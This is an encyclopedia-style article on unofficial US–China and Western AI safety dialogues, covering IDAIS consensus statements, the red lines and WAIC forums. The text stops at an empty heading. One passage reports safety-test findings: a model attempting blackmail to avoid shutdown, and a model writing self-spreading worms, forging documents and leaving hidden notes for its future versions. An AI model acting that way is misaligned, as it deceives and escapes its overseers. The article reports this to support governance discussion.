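# The Shanghai AI safety forums and the International Dialogues on AI Safety: unofficial exchange between Western and Chinese researchers

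## Unofficial talks on AI safety and who organises them

Since 2023, researchers from China and Western countries have discussed the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence through two linked channels. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are invitation-only meetings of senior scientists, each of which has ended with a signed statement. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is a state-backed conference and trade fair held in Shanghai every July, and its many forums include sessions on AI safety. The researchers worry about misuse of powerful systems, for instance to build weapons or attack computer networks, and about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The researchers cannot commit any government to anything, so whether their meetings matter depends on how unofficial diplomacy works.

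### Track one and track two

Diplomats call official talks between governments track one. Track two means talks between private persons, such as scientists and former officials, who cannot bind their governments but may inform them. In track 1.5, a hybrid, serving officials join outside experts but take part unofficially. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) point out in *International AI safety dialogues*, a handbook for organisers of such meetings, that track-two participants can have close professional contacts in government so long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. Fynn Heide went on to co-found the organisation that runs IDAIS, so the handbook is a fair guide to what people in that circle hoped for at the start.

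When choosing participants, which is the first step, Guest and colleagues prefer people with a technical background because they think technical problems more often have a right answer that rivals can look for together. Organisers should run the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation. If the group deadlocks, facilitators can split it into smaller groups and look for a position that everybody can share. The participants may then publish what they agree on, so that each side can see that experts on the other side have the same worry. This could ease a familiar problem in which a government or company skips a costly precaution because it expects its rival to skip it too, and the rival reasons the same way. Finally, the participants take the agreed points to officials in their own countries.

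In Brookings' podcast interview *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave two reasons why officials leave these talks to outsiders. The first is that private individuals can explore ideas for overlapping policy while their governments keep "total deniability", whereas an official who suggested the same idea would come close to making an offer. The second is that officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to do that work. Governments can then adopt some of the results or none.

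In China, academics are often the main conduit for policy ideas and frequently advise senior leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). A Chinese professor may therefore have a shorter path to a decision-maker than an American one. This closeness to leaders also limits what the professor can say in the meeting, and foreign guests must guess how much of what they hear is personal opinion.

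This step also has the thinnest evidence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that track-two statements, including those from IDAIS, informed later official negotiations, but its footnote for the claim cites a study of promising dialogue topics, not a record of any negotiation. In September 2026, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel found a gap between the expectations of former officials and those of people in unofficial talks. He asked seven former US officials and six people active in track-two or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official US–China talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly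 every topic. The survey proves little, because it covered only thirteen people drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating agreement in a track-two meeting as a forecast of agreement between governments.

### The Chatham House rule

Such meetings usually rely on the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute, to help participants speak candidly. Participants may use the information they receive, but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. For example, an American researcher who hears a Chinese colleague admit to a weakness in Chinese safety testing can repeat the point in Washington, but cannot say who made it or that the colleague was there.

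Published accounts of meetings under the rule tend to attribute views to unnamed participants. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion by reporting only what "several" people or "more than one participant" thought, so outsiders cannot tell whether a remark came from a minister's adviser or a graduate student. Guest and colleagues concede that confidentiality weakens accountability, but still judge it worthwhile for this type of meeting. They are less sure about hiding who attends, because secrecy protects people from political attack at home, while a public list of respected names gives the meeting credibility. IDAIS combines closed discussions with public signatures.

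### Two precedents

Writers on AI dialogues often look back to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control. The first, in 1957, brought together 22 scientists from 10 nations, according to the think tank New America. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing the treaties that restricted nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, and the agreements against chemical and biological arms. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host an IDAIS meeting and so has an interest in the comparison. It is also hard to separate the scientists' contribution to those treaties from what the governments wanted anyway.

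The history that Guest and colleagues draw on is more complicated. Pugwash took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, and it seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. The Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Others found the conferences too anti-communist. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs, much as Chinese participants do now. Participants never gave up their national loyalties, though the ideal of scientists working together seems to have preserved some goodwill through the worst periods.

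The nearer precedent is a track two dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) records that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the dialogue and that the two teams have met in neutral countries. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, had led the American side for a couple of years when he described the project at a Brookings (2025) event.

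Looking back on seven years of the dialogue, Edelman said it depends on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, which the two governments lack. The clearest shared interest is keeping dangerous capabilities, especially in biology and hacking, away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and interviewed Edelman, described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing, followed by sudden progress.

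One public product of the talks is a shared glossary of AI terms, released in August 2024, nearly five years after they began. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the exercise was useful for finding out why the two sides define things differently, because this shows where their perceptions of risk diverge. In May 2026, just before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing, CISS's deputy director, Xiao Qian, published a list of narrow topics for cooperation between the two governments, including terminology, exchanges on safety evaluation, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the list and adds that such expert views are not government policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. Edelman and Hass make the case for the talks as insiders who have spent years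 on them, and in their interview they named no government decision that came out of the fourteen rounds.

### Why scientists took up this channel

When the first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023, the US and Chinese governments had no dialogue on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi met late that year and agreed to hold talks (DefenseScoop, 2024), and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that the two sides agreed to discuss areas of concern and share their domestic approaches to AI risk, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems.

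The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw it more as one part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, like earlier talks on climate. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda.

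The Geneva talks had no second round. Concordia AI credits them with one result, the agreement later in 2024 that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons. It says the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again before May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The two countries had some contact in multilateral settings and backed each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. Still, Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject.

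Unofficial meetings became more common in the meantime. Concordia AI counted eight track-two or track-1.5 dialogues on AI between China and the West from 2022 to May 2024, and Kimmel cites a Concordia count of 12 track twos by September 2026, though the two counts may use different definitions. In the Chinese text of the essay on Tsinghua CISS's website, Xiao writes that experts at IDAIS and in the growing number of track twos have already taken up many of the technical questions, and that the main barrier is now more political than technical.

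### The organisers

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF), founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, runs IDAIS. SAIF began in 2023 as a project under the legal and financial umbrella of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the separation was complete and that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity. SAIF also does policy research and advises other organisations. Its largest disclosed support is two grants totalling $1,167,513, recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and listed in the records of the foundation Good Ventures. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a grant listing under SAIF's legal name, shows a further $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. SAIF takes no money from companies that develop AI, which removes one obvious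 reason for suspicion. But all the disclosed money comes from American foundations, and a Chinese sceptic could hold that against SAIF much as American sceptics held Eaton's money against Pugwash.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing, with a second office in Singapore. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to his contributor biography, SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). He also advises WAIC on AI governance, according to Luma's event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. Concordia hosts a safety forum at WAIC, helps to run track-two dialogues, and publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and an annual survey of the field. Much of what English-speaking readers learn about Chinese AI safety policy comes through Concordia, including a good deal of what they know about WAIC.

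Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the IDAIS meeting of July 2025. Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory that builds large models and studies their safety. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national group on AI safety standards in which state bodies hold the vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute is under the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The institute also co-hosted the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the coalition that represents China among national AI safety institutes.

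Yao is based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he leads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the newer College of AI. Xue Lan, an outside adviser to China's State Council, heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads CISS, the Tsinghua institute that is the partner in the Brookings dialogue. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research and convened the first IDAIS meeting with Yao and two Western scientists. Singer and colleagues observe that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities at their universities stay in line with national goals. These institutes are not government offices, but they are less independent of the state than a private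 American university would be.

On the Western side, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, supplies material for agendas. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries to find subjects where they already have common ground.

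The organisers form a small circle, and some belong to more than one group. Saad Siddiqui, that study's first-named author, works for SAIF and is an affiliate of the Oxford group (Foresight Institute, *Saad Siddiqui*). Kwan Yee Ng, who manages track-two dialogues as part of her job at Concordia AI, is another Oxford affiliate (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Kwan Yee Ng*). Ideas can therefore pass easily from one meeting to the next, and a recommendation shared by SAIF, Concordia and Oxford should not be counted as three independent opinions.

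### A smaller meeting at Fudan

The same people also hold much simpler meetings between the large gatherings. On the afternoon of 10 March 2026, SAIF and two university centres, one at Fudan and one at Tongji, held a workshop for nearly twenty experts on the Fudan campus in Shanghai. According to the Fudan centre's account, CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), Emmie Hine of SAIF used the first session to recommend how China might regulate the most advanced AI. In the same session, Li Wenlong of Zhejiang University compared Chinese and American rules, using cases such as AI companions and the labelling of AI-generated content.

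The second session dealt with international agreements. Megan Cansfield and Ben Norman, visiting researchers at SAIF, argued that different categories of AI risk need different kinds of agreement. Sabrina Shih, also a visiting researcher at SAIF, set out three approaches that China and the United States could use to verify each other's commitments on advanced AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shen Yi of Fudan presented China's governance strategy and achievements. The group then discussed which forms of coordination both sides might find feasible, and which diplomatic occasions in 2026 might offer opportunities to pursue them.

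The final session reached "preliminary consensus on follow-up actions", which the account does not specify. The workshop issued no joint statement, but it gave young Western researchers a chance to try out proposals on Chinese scholars and hear their objections early. Much of this work happens outside the formal programme. *Ahead of Beijing*, which the Institute for Security and Technology wrote after a 2026 trip to Fudan and Beijing, describes side meetings, private discussions and conversations over meals as an important part of the visit.

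### A closed series and a public fair

IDAIS resembles the Fudan workshop in form, but its guests are far more famous. SAIF and its partners choose the participants, a few dozen at most, who talk in private for two to four days. Those who agree sign a text.

WAIC is larger than IDAIS and run by the state. Five central government bodies, including the foreign ministry, organised the 2026 conference with the Shanghai government. Tanner and colleagues report that officials announced more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches. Safety is one theme among many, and speakers on the public stages know that the Chinese state is both host and audience. Because it brings so many experts to one city, WAIC has also become a hub for closed workshops and policy dialogues, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes. In 2025, WAIC opened on 26 July, the day after IDAIS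 finished its Shanghai session.

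## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their five statements

IDAIS has met five times: near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. The process runs from a first discussion to a visit to officials, as it did in Shanghai.

### Four days in Shanghai

SAIF and its two Shanghai partners, the Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Lab, convened the group from 22 to 25 July. The best-known guest was Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also lists Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhou Bowen among the scientists. Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Robert Trager of Oxford attended as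 governance experts.

The meeting focused on deception by AI systems and the danger that such systems might escape human control. The participants discussed technical and regulatory ways to prevent or correct this behaviour, then wrote a statement of what they agreed on. Afterwards the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS does not name these people or record their replies.

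IDAIS had followed the same order in Beijing the year before, with discussion and drafting on the first day and visitors on the second. The visitors included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the text. This account is not independent, since FAR.AI was then SAIF's parent organisation, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

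Hinton also had two meetings that week for which official summaries exist. On 24 July, during the dialogue, he met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao, Craig Mundie of Microsoft and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also attended, according to Concordia AI. During WAIC, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

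The English summary of the first meeting, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), consists mostly of courtesies. Chen hoped to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", and the visitors praised the city's progress. The summary does not mention deception, loss of control or IDAIS. In the summary of the second meeting, Hinton warned that AI poses several safety risks and must stay under human control. Concordia AI points out that neither summary specifies the risks discussed. It thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control, because he spoke about it at length in public that week. That is a sensible guess, but outsiders cannot tell whether he brought up the statement or what Chen thought of it.

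### Oxford, Beijing and Venice

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to Tsinghua University, the signatories urged governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, to prevent the worst outcomes from malicious or careless actors and to curb reckless competition. They also wanted public and private money for safety research, and wide sharing of the results. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, one of the four conveners, went further in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, calling on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" a system. Russell added that developers who cannot do so should not build or deploy it. The next three statements also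 place the burden of proof on developers rather than regulators.

In Beijing five months later, the signatories proposed five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines them as follows:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
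- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

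The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a model that could attack a bank by itself would break the cyberattack rule even if it never did so. The rule on power seeking forbids only actions. The deception rule also helps regulators enforce the other four, because they learn about a model largely by testing it and cannot rely on tests that the model can fool.

To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules too weak. Developers would have to use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

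The Venice meeting dealt with how to tell when a model is approaching a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, set at levels of capability that suggest a line may be near. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, which the statement defines as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. States could forbid further training or deployment until outside experts approved the safety case. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if somebody ran it outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

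The Venice signatories also proposed that each country set up an authority to handle AI emergencies, and that an international body bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports and contingency plans. They wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on how one state could verify another's claims about its AI systems. Possible tools include independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A government can inspect companies at home without most of these tools, but it would need something like them before relying on a rival's promise.

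### The Shanghai Consensus

The July 2025 Consensus states that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts, meaning that they can do this and tend to when they get the chance. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Consensus, noted that much of the text echoes earlier statements, but that those had placed the risks largely in the future. The Consensus still treats the worst outcome as a forecast, citing increasing evidence that advanced future systems *may* deceive people and escape control.

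They supported the claim about present systems with several examples and case studies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* recounts some of the growing number of similar findings from that time. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its latest model, on learning in a safety test that it would be shut down, tried to blackmail its creator over an extramarital affair. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw the model try to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself. Testers had set up these situations on purpose, so the results are good evidence that a model can behave this way, which is enough to support a claim about "some" systems, but weaker evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

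The signatories made three demands. They wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They wanted countries to agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design, with safety built in from the start rather than added to a finished model.

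The statement takes safety assurance and an international body from the Venice statement, and red lines from the Beijing statement. It gives research on safe design more prominence than before, apparently because of the meeting's subject. If a model can behave well during a test and differently afterwards, a developer may pass every evaluation honestly and still release something dangerous. More testing can only partly solve that problem. Safe design would avoid it, but nobody yet knew how to build such systems at the level of the leading models, so the signatories asked for research into them.

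### London turns to human attackers

SAIF hosted the fifth meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the group shifted its focus to attacks by people who use AI and treated loss of control as one of the broader risks ahead.

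The full text, which appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), forecasts that on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories counted criminal groups and individuals acting alone as non-state actors. They judged that some damage was already likely because defenders had started late, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. In support, they pointed out that leading AI systems could do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

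The year runs until April 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. Others with access to secret information reached a similar view soon afterwards. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks. CARE's *Intelligence agencies warn that AI is months away from causing havoc* (2026) quotes their warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

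The London statement's remedies are also more practical than the earlier ones. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to a powerful model to repair flaws before criminals got hold of it. Users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and would write them into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. Delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot take them back after release.

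The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years leading systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. They asked governments to require companies that sell custom-made DNA and other genetic material to screen every order for dangerous sequences. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to study ways of removing the most hazardous biological knowledge from training data, though they presented this as a way to gain time.

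The signatories gave the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination. Their focus on terrorists with better weapons may make that easier, because both governments already recognize the danger. The Brookings and Tsinghua group had also found its clearest shared interest in countering this threat. To agree on loss of control, the two governments would first have to agree that it could happen.

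### Who signs

The first four statements have 107 signatures from 58 people. The table groups them by where the signatories worked. It counts Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory of the Venice statement, as FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* does.

| Statement | China | North America | Other countries | SAIF staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
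| Venice, 2024 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 32 |

The Chinese share rose sharply after the first meeting, and since then both sides have looked like full participants. But only seven people signed all four texts: the conveners Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, along with Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of SAIF. The four conveners also signed in London. Agreement from one meeting to the next therefore partly reflects this overlap in signatories.

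Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 15 held university posts and six worked for non-profits or for Concordia AI. Two came from Shanghai AI Lab and two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Three worked for companies: Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Zhu Yibo of the Chinese developer StepFun and Tian Tian of the Chinese security company RealAI. IDAIS gives no current post for the other four, who include Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister. Other former officials have signed too, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sana Khareghani, who used to run the British government's Office for AI.

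Not everyone who attends a dialogue signs its statement. Only some of the participants signed at Ditchley Park. Zhou Bowen took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but IDAIS's list of signatories includes two of his researchers and not him.

The clearest gaps in the signatory lists are among the companies whose behaviour the statements are meant to change. Bowman is the only employee of a Western AI developer on any of the four lists, which include nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta. China has more company signatories, including staff of Zhipu AI and ByteDance, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. No serving American official signed, while some Chinese signatories work for state institutes. The lists also include nobody from an institution in India, Africa or Latin America, which weakens any claim to speak for the world's scientists. Signatories commit only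 themselves, so Bowman's signature did not commit Anthropic to the Shanghai demands.

### What became of the proposals

Others have taken up the red lines more than any other idea in the statements. The World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in its own case for limits on AI behaviour, and Shanghai AI Lab has since written red lines into its risk framework. The biggest campaign began on 22 September 2025, when the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026.

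The Global Call is separate from IDAIS but closely connected to it. One of its three organisers, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was founded by Russell and was a partner in the first IDAIS meeting. The others are the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy non-profit. CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that more than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some researchers at the companies missing from the IDAIS lists are evidently willing to sign a text about red lines.

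The campaign then had difficulty deciding what the lines should be. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a follow-up discussion in Athens that produced seven areas. Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks match the Beijing list. The participants added manipulation and children's safety, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. A few dozen invited scientists can agree on five lines more easily than a worldwide campaign can agree on seven areas, some of which involve things armies and police forces already do.

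By early December 2026, with only a few weeks remaining, governments had reached no such agreement. Their priorities help explain why. Before the UN's dialogue on AI governance that summer, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment) first. Most other groups put safety first.

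The research proposals have needed less from governments. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* set out an international research agenda that includes ways to assess the risk of losing control and to verify that a system works as specified. The institute's executive director, Kwok-Yan Lam, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. This kind of verification is an engineering problem, though, and solving it would not by itself let the US government check what a laboratory in Hangzhou is doing.

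### Vague, repetitive and unenforceable

The statements are open to criticism. The Beijing signatories did not explain how much power is "undue", or how an evaluator would measure it. Participants have repeated the call for safety assurance in various forms at successive meetings. Some demands have also softened. The one-third share of research budgets in the Beijing statement became "a significant fraction" of spending in Venice, and the London statement gives no figure.

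A more serious weakness is that the London statement does not say whether any AI system had crossed the red lines drawn in Beijing two years earlier. If the people who drew the lines do not announce a crossing, it is hard to see who else would. The Beijing signatories had ruled out systems able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, and systems that substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The London signatories described systems that can carry out hacking operations which once took specialists weeks, and that give users "substantial virology uplift", meaning real help with work on viruses. The capabilities that worried them are at least close to the Beijing lines, but the phrase "red line" does not appear in their statement.

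Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the first three statements, thinks the Beijing list is incomplete. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he proposes "human redlines" alongside those for machines, including a rule against giving up meaningful human control. The Beijing rules limit what an AI system may do, but they would not stop a general or a company from handing it control.

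IDAIS described the aims of the first meeting as building a shared understanding of the risks, informing talks between governments and laying the foundations for further cooperation. The organisers say they never set out to write law. The Beijing signatories called their list of red lines non-exhaustive, promised to build on it, and asked for methods to make the lines testable before any system came near them. The London signatories likewise presented their measures as "illustrative steps". Repeating a demand is also useful in this kind of diplomacy, since one signed by 15 people in China and 17 elsewhere in 2025 is harder to dismiss as one country's idea than the same demand from a mostly Western group in 2023.

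This is a fair reply to the complaint about enforcement, because private scientists cannot enforce anything. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about vagueness, because the signatories do not need a government's permission to publish a test for each red line or to say which existing models fail it.

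## Safety sessions at the World AI Conference in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Lab, with help from Concordia AI, published tests of roughly this kind at WAIC in July 2025, just after the Shanghai dialogue ended. The two organisations had set red lines for several kinds of risk, and the laboratory checked 18 AI models against them. The conference programme also included government ministers and dancing robots. WAIC is made up of several events, and a foreign researcher can do very different things in each.

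### Who controls which part

WAIC began in 2018, a year after China's first national AI strategy. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as "Shanghai's baby", in contrast to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Cyberspace Administration of China runs. That agency regulates chatbots and other public AI services, but it was not one of the five central bodies that organised WAIC with the city in 2026. Visitors to WAIC therefore probably meet more of the people who fund and promote Chinese AI than of those who license it.

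Recent programmes suggest the following division.

| Part of WAIC | Who runs it | What a foreign researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Opening ceremony and main forum | Central ministries and Shanghai's government | Listen, unless famous enough to be a keynote speaker |
| Ministerial meeting | The Chinese government | Very little, since it is for official delegations |
| Plenary sessions | Chinese institutions, with officials on stage | Speak by invitation |
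| Public forums | Universities, companies and groups such as Concordia AI | Speak, ask questions and meet people |
| Closed workshops | Chinese institutes, sometimes with Western partners | Take part in discussion by invitation |

Leaders give their speeches in a building across the street from the exhibition, the China technology scholar Samm Sacks writes in DigiChina's *Forum*. Speakers there choose their words carefully because companies study them for guidance. Even so, at the 2025 main forum Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop in ways humans cannot predict or control. Concordia AI noted that he had not spoken publicly about such dangers before. Hinton and Bengio gave keynote speeches at the same forum, and Russell and Hadfield joined a panel with Yao and Zhou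 Bowen.

More than 30 countries and international organisations attended the ministerial meeting in 2025, and about 80 attended in 2026. The official summary of the 2025 meeting gave safety much less prominence than help for countries that lack AI.

Most foreign researchers speak at the smaller forums. Concordia AI counted 15 WAIC forums on AI safety and governance in 2024, and 16 of the more than 100 forums in 2025. The commercial side is much larger. At the close of the 2026 conference, investors and officials signed agreements for 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion).

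### Who comes and who stays away

The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports 1,568 experts for that year, including 432 foreign speakers and 11 winners of the Turing Award, Nobel Prize or Fields Medal. Foreigners made up more than a quarter of the experts, but the city does not say how many came from Western countries or worked on safety.

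American representation has declined as the conference has grown, according to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026). Elon Musk debated the future of AI there in 2019 with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and remained a prominent participant until 2025. Eric Schmidt and Hinton attended in 2025, but neither they nor Musk came in 2026. Thome also lists Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023, among the missing regulars.

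Some Western experts still came, although these famous people did not. Bengio and the American sociologist Alondra Nelson spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2026, and members of American and British delegations attended a closed safety dialogue that week.

### Concordia AI's 2024 forum

A deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government opened Concordia AI's forum, one of the smaller sessions, on 5 July 2024. Speakers covered research, testing, regulation and international cooperation. According to Concordia AI (2024), panellists from China and the United States agreed that existing methods could not ensure the safety of AI models. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted researchers to detect early when AI agents, which complete tasks on their own, adopt dangerous intermediate goals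 such as seeking power.

The Chinese speakers disagreed about how much to spend on these problems. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed 10% of AI research and development, while Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported the one-third share in the Beijing statement. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law described China as a "leading follower" whose rules must leave room for the technology to develop.

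Speakers disagreed about what international meetings are for. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued for "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". He thought leaders might take years to settle on common rules, but experts could exchange good practices immediately and each country could apply them at home. Others wanted more formal arrangements. Robert Trager proposed common standards, with international reporting to give countries a reason to follow them, and Yi Zeng wanted a central AI office at the United Nations. Sheehan's approach suits WAIC better because researchers can learn about better tests at a public forum and use them at home, even though nobody there can commit a government.

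### The first safety plenary

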